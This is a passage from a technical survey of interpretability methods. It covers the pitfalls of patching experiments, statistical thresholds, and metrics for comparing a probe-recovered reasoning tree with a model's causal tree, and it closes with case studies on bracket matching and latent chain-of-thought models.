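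Averages avoid the worst of this but can also be unnatural. Mueller cites the example of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre, a combination that never occurs. Resampled states do occur, but a single one may carry unrelated information, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacements per prompt. When testing a premise, the best source of replacement states is usually the prompt with that premise altered, because researchers know exactly what changed.

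An intervention can put a natural state into an unnatural combination. The clearest test of the chain changes P1 to "A is false" and restores the original state for B, which leaves the model with B but without the fact that supported it. If this combination never occurs otherwise, the model's answer may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can make the combination less unusual by adding "G is true" and "G implies B" to some prompts, so that B is sometimes true when A is false, and checking that the model handles those prompts correctly.

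*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often push a network's states outside their normal distribution. This is harmless if the unusual part of the state has no effect on later layers, but if it activates a route that ordinary inputs never use, the experiment may seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't have.

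*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks patched states automatically. It fits a normal distribution to each component's usual states, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the distance of the patched state a:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags any state with a distance D above 2. That cut-off looks much too low for a whole state, because normally distributed states with d dimensions have a typical distance of about √d, or 64 when d is 4,096. A better cut-off would be based on the distances of ordinary states not used in the fit. The library also treats a flagged patch as suspect if it has at least 10% of the full effect, but a patch on a real edge would have a large effect too, so the flag is a reason to investigate the edge rather than evidence that it is false.

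### A direction that works only when patched

Researchers often patch one direction within a state instead of the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, shows how this can produce a convincing result from a direction the network does not use. Take a network with three hidden neurons:

- h₁ copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- h₂ is always zero, but the output would respond to it.
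- h₃ copies the input and passes it to the output.

Suppose a network has three neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. With an input of 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and y is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and y is 5. We patch the first run with the second, but only along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise by equal amounts. The average of these two neurons is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and y is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

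The patch produces exactly the donor's output without changing h₃, the only neuron through which the input normally affects the output. It does this by using the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which is 0 on every input without the patch. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely with the donor's values would give (5, 0, 1) and leave y at 1.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no path to the output and patch what remains. In the example, only h₂ remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes. The second is to compare how much each part varies across ordinary prompts, since an idle part will hardly vary.

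The same thing can happen in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes a result for one direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. The edit along a direction is never longer than the full difference between the two states, so a check for unusually large changes may not detect the problem.

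In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives the objection some merit by noting that a direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state. Part of a state can legitimately have a larger effect than the whole if the rest of the state has the opposite effect.

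A learned direction for B that outperforms the whole state therefore needs further checks, but it isn't necessarily false. Despite the reply, the toy network still shows that such a failure is possible.

### Damage that looks like an effect

The logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model usually favours the wrong answer on the altered prompt, so damage that makes it less certain will look like a partial recovery. In the example with invented logits, Y was −3 on the altered prompt and +4 on the original. A patch that erased all preference between the answers would bring Y to 0 and score 3/7, or 0.43, for restoring the answer. Restoring the state at the end of P2 scored only slightly higher, at 0.5. When the test is to corrupt the answer instead, erasing all preference scores 4/7, or 0.57. Corrupting the state at the end of P2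 scored 0.8, which is more convincing because the model came to favour "false".

To detect this, researchers can look at the two logits separately and run a control patch of the same size. A follow-up experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* shows that the kind of control matters. Qwen3.5-4B was reasoning about several candidates and was about to name one, here called X. The researchers either replaced the model's layer-20 state with various other states from the same text or added noise to it, then recorded which candidate the model named next.

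| Replacement | Named Z next (%) | Named X next (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same state | 0 | 99.8 |
| State from just before a mention of Z | 70.0 | 27.7 |
| State from a random position | 8.6 | 52.4 |
| State from another mention of X | 0.6 | 98.2 |
| Noise of matching size | 0.3 | 99.0 |

Random noise changed almost nothing, but a real state from a random position stopped the model from naming X almost half the time. Researchers who used only noise as a control would therefore have underestimated how much an irrelevant patch can disrupt the model. The 70% effect is still far above the 8.6% from random positions, so it depends on the candidate. For an edge from P1, the equivalent control is a patch from a prompt in which an irrelevant premise, such as P4, has changed.

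Gong and colleagues matched their control even more closely. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, which ranked no better than chance.

### Checking that the intervention can work

Finding no effect means little unless the same intervention can change the answer somewhere. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* set this condition in advance for its main causal experiment. The experiment steered the state at layer 20 in the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a chosen candidate, with a push 0.4 times the size of the state. Before interpreting the results, the paper tested the same push at the point where the model was about to give its final answer. The push should have been able to change the answer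 there, but it changed none of 400 answers.

The push changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at other positions, so the code was having some effect. Without the check, the researchers could have reported that steering along the probe's direction doesn't affect the answer, and concluded that the model doesn't use that direction.

Replacing the states at every position after the chosen layer is a simple positive check for patching. It must reproduce the donor's answer exactly, because the later layers then receive nothing from the original run. If this check passes but the patch at the end of P2 has no effect, the code is sound and the information reaches the answer some other way. The equivalent check for blocked attention is the full block on P1. If that leaves the answer unchanged, blocking a single edge from P1 cannot be expected to change it.

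Even when an intervention works, a small measured effect does not prove that there is no effect. In the state-swapping experiment, the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases with a swap and 0.3% without one. The researchers had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as none, so they do not claim that the final answer is independent of the state. Ruling out an edge requires setting that limit first, then testing enough prompts to show that the effect lies below it.

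### Testing many edges

A test at the usual 5% level finds an effect that isn't there one time in twenty. If none of the eleven possible edges in the five-premise problem were real and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43

An automatic search over the 28,512 connections between heads in GPT-2 small would return about 1,400 false edges at the same level.

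The strictest common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the eleven edges would have to pass at 0.45%. This suits a small tree, where one false edge changes the whole account. In larger searches it discards too many real edges, so researchers usually control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false results among those they accept. Ahmad and colleagues set this share at 5%. Of the 13 components they rejected, seven showed almost no response and six narrowly missed the corrected cut-off. Those six may well be real, so an edge that fails after correction is best recorded as undecided unless its effect is also shown to be small.

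## Building the causal tree and scoring agreement

Interventions give a measured effect for each of the eleven possible edges in the five-premise problem. To build a causal tree, researchers must use these effects to classify each edge as present, absent or undetermined. They should fix the classification rule before they compare the causal tree with the recovered one. Otherwise they can raise the agreement by moving the threshold until the edges that the probe returned count as present.

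### How large an effect has to be

Almost any patch changes the answer a little, so a nonzero effect is not enough to justify adding an edge to the tree. The threshold should be based on the effects of control interventions, which disturb the model in a similar way but add no information relevant to the question. Those effects can be large. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), patching three random attention heads gave an effect of about 0.4 on the study's scale, so a threshold of 0.2 would have accepted heads picked by chance.

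Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested such a control on image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its average. As a control, they made a change of the same size in the same place but shuffled its values, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In MambaVision-T, replacing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, replacing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did. Comparing against the control can therefore reveal a block's real contribution, and without that comparison the drop in MambaVision-T would have looked like evidence of such a contribution.

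The control for a premise edge is a patch from a prompt in which only a distractor has changed, and the distractor has to come before the patched position. If the distractor, P4, comes later, the states at that position are identical in both prompts, so the control patch changes nothing. Shuffling the values of the real patch also works as a control, but like random noise, it may set the threshold too low.

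The threshold must also account for the number of tests. With eleven edges and the strict correction, an effect must be larger than all but 0.45% of the controls. This requires about 220 controls. With fewer, even an effect larger than every control would not be rare enough. Researchers should average each control over as many problems as they use for the real edges, since effects from single problems vary more and would set the threshold too high.

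Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built their controls from edges. Starting from a circuit, which is a set of connections that supposedly performs a task, they added a random path and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. They then compared each original edge with these presumably irrelevant ones, using

δ(e) = mean over prompts of |score with edge e − score without it|

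The absolute value stops increases on some prompts from cancelling decreases on others. It also makes every edge look at least slightly important, which is why the comparison is necessary. Two of the four circuits that earlier work found in trained transformers turned out to contain unnecessary edges. But this test assumes that an edge matters until the data show otherwise. A causal tree needs the opposite assumption, because it should include only edges that the interventions have established.

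### Present, absent or undetermined

Let τ be the threshold. An edge is present if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies outside the range from −τ to τ, absent if the whole interval lies inside, and undetermined otherwise. The table applies this rule to three invented results with τ = 0.10.

| Edge | Effect | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 → C | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.65 | present |
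| P4 → C | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | absent |
| B → C | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 | undetermined |

The interval for B → C excludes zero, so this edge would pass an ordinary significance test. But the effect may be no larger than that of an irrelevant patch. Testing more problems would narrow the interval and might show whether it is larger.

Researchers can compute the intervals with a bootstrap. They draw problems at random from their sample, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the same size, and recompute the average effect. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Kousar and Zia used this procedure, and they set the range that counted as "no effect" before their main runs. For MambaVision-T, the interval for the average difference between real and control damage ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside their limit of 0.10, which supports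 a claim of no effect.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It chooses where to patch on 128 questions, tests on 512 others, and requires patching between two conditions to have an effect in both directions. Testing on separate questions is worth copying, because some of the effect at the best location found in a search is usually due to luck. Requiring both directions is too strict for premises, because a real edge can show an effect under noising but not denoising, or the reverse. Recording which direction showed the effect is better.

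Averaging effects across problems can also produce a tree that the model never uses. If a model follows the chain on half the problems and the star on the other half, the average effects will support the edges of both. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Researchers should therefore look at the effects on individual problems before drawing one tree for all of them.

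They can also repeat the whole procedure on resampled data and compare the results. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times per task for circuits in three models, using the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

The average was only 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their method used gradient estimates to select edges from a whole network, so a tree of eleven edges, each tested exactly, should be more stable. But if the causal tree does change this much between samples, no single recovered tree can match every version.

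Some of this variation may not matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits contained different edges, but the edges shared by most frequency groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Two lists of heads can therefore differ even when the model does the same thing. In a premise tree, the edge from P1 to B should count as the same edge whichever heads carry it.

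Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's accuracy can appear as much as 85 percentage points higher if the test keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only the selected ones. A joint test of a causal tree should likewise keep only the edges in the tree.

### Why total effects do not give edges

A total effect shows only that one statement is an ancestor of another, meaning that some path of edges leads from the first to the second. If researchers drew an edge for every total effect, the tree for the chain would contain P1 → C and P2 → C as well as the four gold edges.

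Deleting every edge that a longer path could explain would correct this tree but introduce errors into others. Some models may use P1 both directly and through B, and the deletion would remove the direct edge. Researchers therefore have to measure each edge's direct effect.

The causal tree contains only what the answer depends on. It includes an edge from P1 to B only if changing P1 changes the state for B and that change affects the answer. If the model derives B but does not use it to produce the answer, the edge does not belong in the tree.

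### The scores

Let R be the set of edges in the recovered tree and K the set in the causal tree. |R| is the number of edges in R, and R ∩ K contains the edges that both trees share. Edge F1 is

edge F1 = 2 |R ∩ K| / (|R| + |K|)

The score is 1 when the trees are identical and 0 when they share no edges. Edges have a direction, so A → B does not match B → A. Zhong and colleagues use the same score to compare recovered graphs with gold graphs.

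Applying the same formula to sets other than the edges gives two more lenient scores. Premise-set F1 compares the premises that have a path to the answer in each tree, ignoring the steps between them. Ancestor F1 compares the pairs of statements in which the first is an ancestor of the second, so P1 → C in one tree gets credit when the other tree has P1 → B → C.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts disagreements:

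SHD = |R| + |K| − 2 |R ∩ K|

This version assumes that each possible edge can point only one way, as in the five-premise problem. When edges can point either way, the usual definition counts a reversed edge as one error.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong predictions instead of wrong edges. Their method is for data from a system in which nobody has intervened. To calculate how a change in node i would affect node j, it adjusts for the nodes that the estimated graph lists as direct causes of i. The structural intervention distance is

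SID(K, R) = number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which R can give the wrong effect of i on j, if K is the true graph

In their example with five nodes, adding one edge to the true graph gives a SID of 0, and reversing one edge gives 8, though the Hamming distance is 1 in both cases. Extra edges do not increase the SID as long as the estimate also contains all the true ones. The SID also depends on which graph is treated as true, so SID(K, R) and SID(R, K) can differ.

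All these scores need a definite set of recovered edges. A probe usually gives each edge a probability, and the cut-off decides how many edges it returns. Average precision avoids the cut-off by ranking all possible edges from most to least probable:

AP = (1 / |K|) · sum over edges e in K of [(edges of K ranked at or above e) / (rank of e)]

It is 1 if the probe ranks every causal edge above every other edge.

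Research on written proofs has scored agreement on whole steps, which is stricter than scoring individual edges. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of science questions with gold trees, and scored model-written trees on their leaves, their steps and the wording of their intermediate conclusions. A step counts as correct only if all its inputs match the gold tree. When the model received no distractors, its F1 was 99.0% for leaves but 51.5% for steps, and 35.3% of its trees were entirely correct.

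Some of those low scores were unfair. If the gold tree combines three premises at once and the model first combines two of them, the leaves score 100% and the steps 0%, although both proofs are valid. In a sample of 50 trees, human judges accepted 58%, while only 35.6% passed the automatic scoring. But for a causal tree, a step score of 0 would be right here, because the two trees describe different computations.

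### The five-premise problem

Suppose the probe returns exactly the four gold edges: P1 → B, P2 → B, B → C and P3 → C. Interventions find that P1, P2 and P3 each act directly on C, and that B has no effect. The causal tree is therefore a star:

```
P1  A is true    ───┐
P2  A implies B  ───┼──>  C is true
P3  B implies C  ───┘
```

The trees share one edge, P3 → C.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
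|---|---|---|
| Premise-set F1 | 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) | 1.0 |
| Ancestor F1 | 2 × 3 / (6 + 3) | 0.67 |
| Edge F1 | 2 × 1 / (4 + 3) | 0.29 |
| Step F1 | 2 × 0 / (2 + 1) | 0 |
| Structural Hamming distance | 4 + 3 − 2 × 1 | 5 |

The probe selected the right premises but misidentified how the model uses them. Premise-set F1 alone would indicate perfect agreement. Ancestor F1 is also fairly high because all three premises lead to C in both trees. Only the three pairs that involve B lower the score.

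The SID is 2 if the causal tree counts as true and 3 if the recovered tree does, out of 42 ordered pairs of nodes. These low values are misleading. SID(K, R) does not count the main disagreement, which is whether changing B changes the answer. The recovered tree lists P1 and P2 as the causes of B, and after adjusting for them, data from a star would correctly show that B has no effect on C. The two errors that SID(K, R) does count concern the effect of changing C on P1 and P2, which is of no interest here. SID suits fields where researchers cannot intervene, but in a transformer they can swap the state for B and see whether the answer changes.

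For average precision, suppose the probe ranks the four gold edges first, with P3 → C in fourth place, followed by P1 → C and P2 → C. The score is (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6) / 3, or 0.38. A random ranking would average 0.42. (In long lists, random rankings score about the share of true edges, which is 0.27 here, but that shortcut is too low for a list of eleven.)

If the interventions had left B → C undetermined, edge F1 would be 0.29 with the edge absent and 0.50 with it present. When an edge is undetermined, researchers should report both scores, because dropping the edge from the calculation would hide how much the score depends on it.

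### What guessing would score

Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, shows why such scores need a chance baseline. In one example, the true graph has five nodes and eight edges, and random graphs with seven edges reach a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75. Random graphs score this well because the true graph is so dense that a guessed edge is usually right.

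If M is the number of possible edges and a guess contains as many edges as the recovered tree, the expected score is

expected edge F1 = 2 |R| |K| / (M (|R| + |K|))

For the five-premise problem, this is 2 × 4 × 3 / (11 × 7), or 0.31. The recovered tree scored 0.29, so it does no better than four edges picked at random. Its Hamming distance of 5 is also slightly worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing.

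Petersen derived the formula for undirected graphs. It applies here because each of the eleven edges can point only one way and no combination of them forms a cycle. When there are several intermediate conclusions, researchers can sample random graphs and score those instead.

The guesses should contain as many edges as the recovered tree because returning every edge or none can score well on some measures. Returning all eleven edges would give an edge F1 of 0.43, and returning none would give a Hamming distance of 3, both better than the probe's scores. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) matches the number of edges for this reason when it compares Hamming distances with those of random graphs.

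A low score can still be strong evidence that two graphs agree more than chance would predict when there are many possible edges. Petersen compared a graph an algorithm estimated from health data with one experts drew. Each graph had 30 edges, and they shared 10, which gives an F1 of 0.33. But with 231 possible edges, the probability of sharing that many by chance is 0.2%.

Small trees can show high agreement by chance. Even if the causal tree were the gold tree, four random edges would match at least three of its edges 8.8% of the time. On a single five-premise problem, only a perfect match would be significant at the 5% level, so researchers need to pool many problems.

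A uniform guess is also a weak baseline because it may pick edges that do not form a proof. Stricter baselines keep the recovered tree's shape, with two premises leading to B and one to C. They either pick the three premises at random from all five or keep the correct three and shuffle their positions.

| Score | Recovered tree | Random premises (average) | Right premises, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
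| Premise-set F1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Ancestor F1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Edge F1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Hamming distance | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

The recovered tree scores higher than random premises on every measure because the probe found the right premises. Shuffling those premises doesn't change the scores, so none of the agreement comes from how the probe arranged them. To support a claim about structure, the recovered tree would have to score higher than the shuffled baseline. That baseline can be high, since shuffled trees would average an edge F1 of 0.67 if the model did follow the chain.

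These baselines test the scores but not the procedure that produced the causal tree. Researchers can test that procedure by running all of it on a network that should not contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several such networks, including copies with only one block reset to random weights and checkpoints from partway through training. These networks may hardly respond to any premise, which would make effects relative to the total meaningless, so the comparison should use raw logit differences.

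### Comparing three trees in pairs

With G for the gold tree, there are three comparisons to make:

| Pair | What it tests | Edge F1 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R and G | whether the probe finds the correct proof | 1.0 |
| K and G | whether the model follows that proof | 0.29 |
| R and K | whether the probe finds what the answer depends on | 0.29 |

Only the comparison between R and K tests the recovered tree as an account of the model. But it is hard to interpret without the other two, because two trees that both resemble the gold tree must resemble each other. With SHD for the Hamming distance,

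SHD(R, K) ≤ SHD(R, G) + SHD(G, K)

If the recovered and causal trees each differ from the gold tree by one edge, they differ from each other by at most two. A probe that only computes the gold tree from the prompt would therefore produce a tree that matches the causal tree of any model that follows the correct proof, while capturing nothing about how the model reaches its answer.

The edges on which K and G differ avoid this problem. On each of them, R has to side with one or the other:

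share siding with the model = (edges where R = K but K ≠ G) / (edges where K ≠ G)

Here R = K means that both trees include the edge or both leave it out. A probe that only reproduces the gold tree scores 0, and one that perfectly recovers the model's dependencies scores 1. In the example, K and G differ on five edges, and the recovered tree matches the gold tree on all five.

Another check uses problems that have the same gold tree but different causal trees. Researchers swap the recovered trees between these problems and recompute the agreement. If the agreement stays the same, it came from the shared gold tree. If it drops, the probe has picked up something about how the model reached its answer to each problem.

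A correct answer does not show that K matches G. In *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a system to output both an answer and a proof. On problems requiring five inference steps, it answered every question correctly, but only 72.2% of its proofs exactly matched the gold proofs. These proofs are outputs, not causal trees, so they do not show what the answers depended on.

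Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, came closer to measuring that. For each step of a model's written reasoning, they estimated how much the prediction of that step depended on earlier steps that it did not logically need. The proportion of such dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the final answer was correct.

### Which problems are informative

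Problems that the model solves by the only available proof are the least useful for testing the probe, because all three trees are likely to match. Wrong answers are more useful. Suppose the model answers "false" although C follows from the premises, and interventions show that P2 had no effect. If the probe still returns all four gold edges, it is picking up the logic of the prompt rather than the premises the model used. If the recovered tree also lacks the edge from P2, it agrees with the causal tree where both differ from the gold tree, so that agreement cannot be due to both matching the gold tree.

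Patching experiments usually keep only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. To include wrong answers, researchers can measure the score of the answer the model gave minus the score of the competing answer. They still need an edit that changes this difference substantially, or there is no total effect to trace.

Problems with several proofs are useful for a similar reason. With the extra rule "D implies C" (P6), one gold tree uses P1, P2 and P3, and another uses P4 and P6. A probe that tracks the model should return the proof the model used on each problem. Where the model uses both, researchers need the interaction terms described earlier. Hou and colleagues left out deeper problems, which made scoring against a gold tree simpler but also removed cases that could have shown whether the probe's tree differs from the model's.

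Researchers should also choose problems and interventions on which rival structures predict different answers. In the earlier table comparing the chain, the star and the surface shortcut, the chain and the star gave the same answer in seven of the nine rows. If the model's true structure were a star, a recovered chain would still predict 78% of the results. It would score 0 on the other two rows, where the state for B conflicts with the premises.

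### What to report

A reader who wants to check a claim that a recovered tree matches a model's dependencies needs:

- every edge tested, including those from distractors, and the change to the prompt that tested it;
- the threshold, the controls behind it and whether the researchers fixed it in advance;
- the effect and confidence interval for each edge, and how many edges remain undetermined;
- the stability of the causal tree when the researchers resample the problems;
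- premise-set, ancestor and edge F1 for all three pairs of trees, with the number of edges in each tree;
- the same scores for random edges and for the right premises in shuffled places;
- separate results for wrong answers and for problems with several proofs;
- how often the recovered tree sides with the causal tree where that tree and the gold one differ.

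## Accurate recovery, different route

In the worked example, a probe recovered the gold tree exactly, but the hypothetical model combined the premises in a star. Researchers have found similar mismatches in real networks, though mostly in small ones and on tasks simpler than proofs.

### Nested brackets

Sharma and colleagues trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The nesting forms a tree, so each position has a depth (the number of open brackets) and each pair of positions has a distance within the tree. Zhong and colleagues probe for the same two quantities in proofs.

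The models have two layers with one attention head each. When a closing bracket's partner was at least ten positions back, the main models chose the right bracket at least 98.2% of the time.

A linear probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67. The correlation for distance was only 0.35, so "accurate recovery" describes depth better than distance. On four harder versions of the task, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variation. Another probe always identified the bracket that needed a match.

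The researchers then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. In a separate test, they blocked the second layer's attention from the closing position to the matching bracket. The table gives the change in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Same intervention on random directions or a random edge |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
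| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Remove 32 distance directions | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Removing the depth direction caused no drop on the harder versions. Removing the distance directions had less effect than removing random ones until the removal took out a large part of the 64-dimensional state.

Patching showed where the match happens. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong partner, then restored the original states at the closing position. This recovered none of the original behavior when done before the second layer's attention, and all of it when done after. As the researchers note, the full recovery was guaranteed, because no later component takes information from any other position. The failed recovery is more informative because it shows that the closing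 position must get the bracket's type through that one attention step.

This is strong evidence that the answer depends on the edge. The evidence that depth and distance don't matter is weaker, partly because the removal test is not very sensitive. When the researchers removed the direction that encodes the bracket to be matched, which the model certainly needs, the effect was also much smaller than that of blocking the edge. The accuracy measure may also miss a use of depth, because it covers only the matching of pairs. Strings in this task have a maximum depth, so a model needs depth to know when it must close a bracket.

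The removal may also have come too late. The probes read the state after the last layer, when the second layer has already retrieved the bracket. If the researchers removed the directions at that point too, this could not have changed where the head attended.

A further test suggests that the directions affect the second layer's attention. The researchers removed them from the queries and keys that determine it. The attention weight on the matching bracket, normally about 0.98 or more, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decoded geometry. However, they report no control with random directions for this test, and one is necessary because removing eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.485.

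So the output does not seem to depend directly on depth or distance, but both may help the head find the right bracket. A state for B in a premise tree could have the same role. Removing it just before the model answers might leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had used it earlier to select which premises to attend to.

One additional training run reached similar accuracy with the first layer doing the matching instead of the second. Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference among four models they trained to make a verb agree with its subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three models' accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent part of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

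### Latent thoughts that resemble a search

Latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in vectors instead of text, repeatedly feeding the last hidden state back in as the next input before answering. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of training GPT-2 to reason this way. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with vectors, while CODI trains the vectors to match the hidden states of a model that writes its steps out.

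Earlier researchers had found readable structure in both. On graph problems, which ask where a chain of statements like "Every A is a B" leads, Coconut seemed to carry out a breadth-first search. Its early vectors spread probability over several candidate nodes, and its later ones concentrated probability on nodes that lead to the target. On arithmetic problems, CODI's vectors often decoded to the intermediate results of the written solution.

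Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in models that lacked the supposed mechanism. One control was trained in the same stages as Coconut but used learned pause tokens instead of vectors, so no hidden state fed back into the next thought. It showed the search pattern as clearly as Coconut did. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages showed the reverse pattern, with probability on the right nodes falling at greater depths. On arithmetic, the pause tokens decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did.

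These controls show that the patterns do not depend on the feedback, but they do not show whether the vectors affect the answer. To test this, the researchers also removed all the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model (GPT-2) | Graph, intact | Graph, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
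| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut's vectors look most like a search on the graph problems, but it solves those almost as well without them. On arithmetic, its accuracy drops by 28 points without them. A version based on Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern, with accuracy staying at 99.6% on graphs and falling from 33.2% to 12.1% on arithmetic.

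The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, possibly because mixing the stages preserved its ability to write out steps, so it could fall back on text. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

Removal can hurt a model even if the thoughts carry no intermediate results. In the Llama version, removing the pause tokens lowered arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, although the tokens are identical for every problem. The model may need the extra positions for computation, or it may perform poorly on a format it did not see in training.

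An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because another route may take over once the thoughts are gone. The researchers therefore ran a second test with the thoughts in place. They gave the model a prompt with a different answer, restored individual states from the original run, and measured

recovery = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched)

where each KL is the divergence from the model's output on the original prompt. On graph problems, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing, while restoring the states at the prompt's tokens recovered most of the original output. The answer therefore seems to come from the prompt even when the thoughts are available. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together had a strong effect in Coconut and CODI. In the Llama version of Coconut it had almost none, even though removing the thoughts cost 21 points. That model needs its thoughts, but they are not enough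 to restore the answer when the prompt points to another one.

Aswal and colleagues argue that a model's use of the thoughts is a matter of degree. Amplifying certain directions in the thoughts by up to 100 times changed the answers to graph problems more often than amplifying random directions did. This shows that the answers can respond to these directions, but not that they do so when the directions are at their normal size. Better evidence comes from patching attention outputs separately, which showed that the thoughts had a small effect on graph problems too.

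### Influence between latent steps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied how latent steps affect one another. They trained Coconut and CODI models with six latent steps and up to four billion parameters, then set one step at a time to zero. On grade-school maths problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The middle steps often mattered most.

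To draw a graph, the researchers measured how zeroing step t changes the answer that the model would give at a later step s:

W(t, s) = mean over problems of KL(answer at s ‖ answer at s with step t zeroed)

They kept only the strongest arrow from each step, and only if it was at least a tenth of the largest value. In written reasoning, the arrows mostly joined neighbouring steps. In the latent models, many arrows skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last one.

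W measures a total effect, so it does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that influence often bypasses intermediate steps. After step 1 changes, the model recomputes steps 2 to 5, so an arrow from step 1 to step 6 includes any influence that passes through them. Even a strict chain could produce that arrow if the answer at step 6 is more sensitive than earlier answers.

They also compared two ways of reading the steps, using yes-or-no questions that the model answered inconsistently across repeated samples. In the model's normal answer format, one answer dominated from the first steps. With a separate probe prompt, both answers had substantial support until the final step. A probe may therefore recover support for an answer that the model is already unlikely to output.

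### Premises in order and out of order

Networks of the same design can take different routes to the answer on problems with the same gold tree. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of equations, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the value of the last variable, modulo 23, without writing any steps. Each equation works like a premise, and a and b are intermediate conclusions.

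One model received the equations in the order of the calculation. After training on problems of up to five steps, it solved all new problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems, and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

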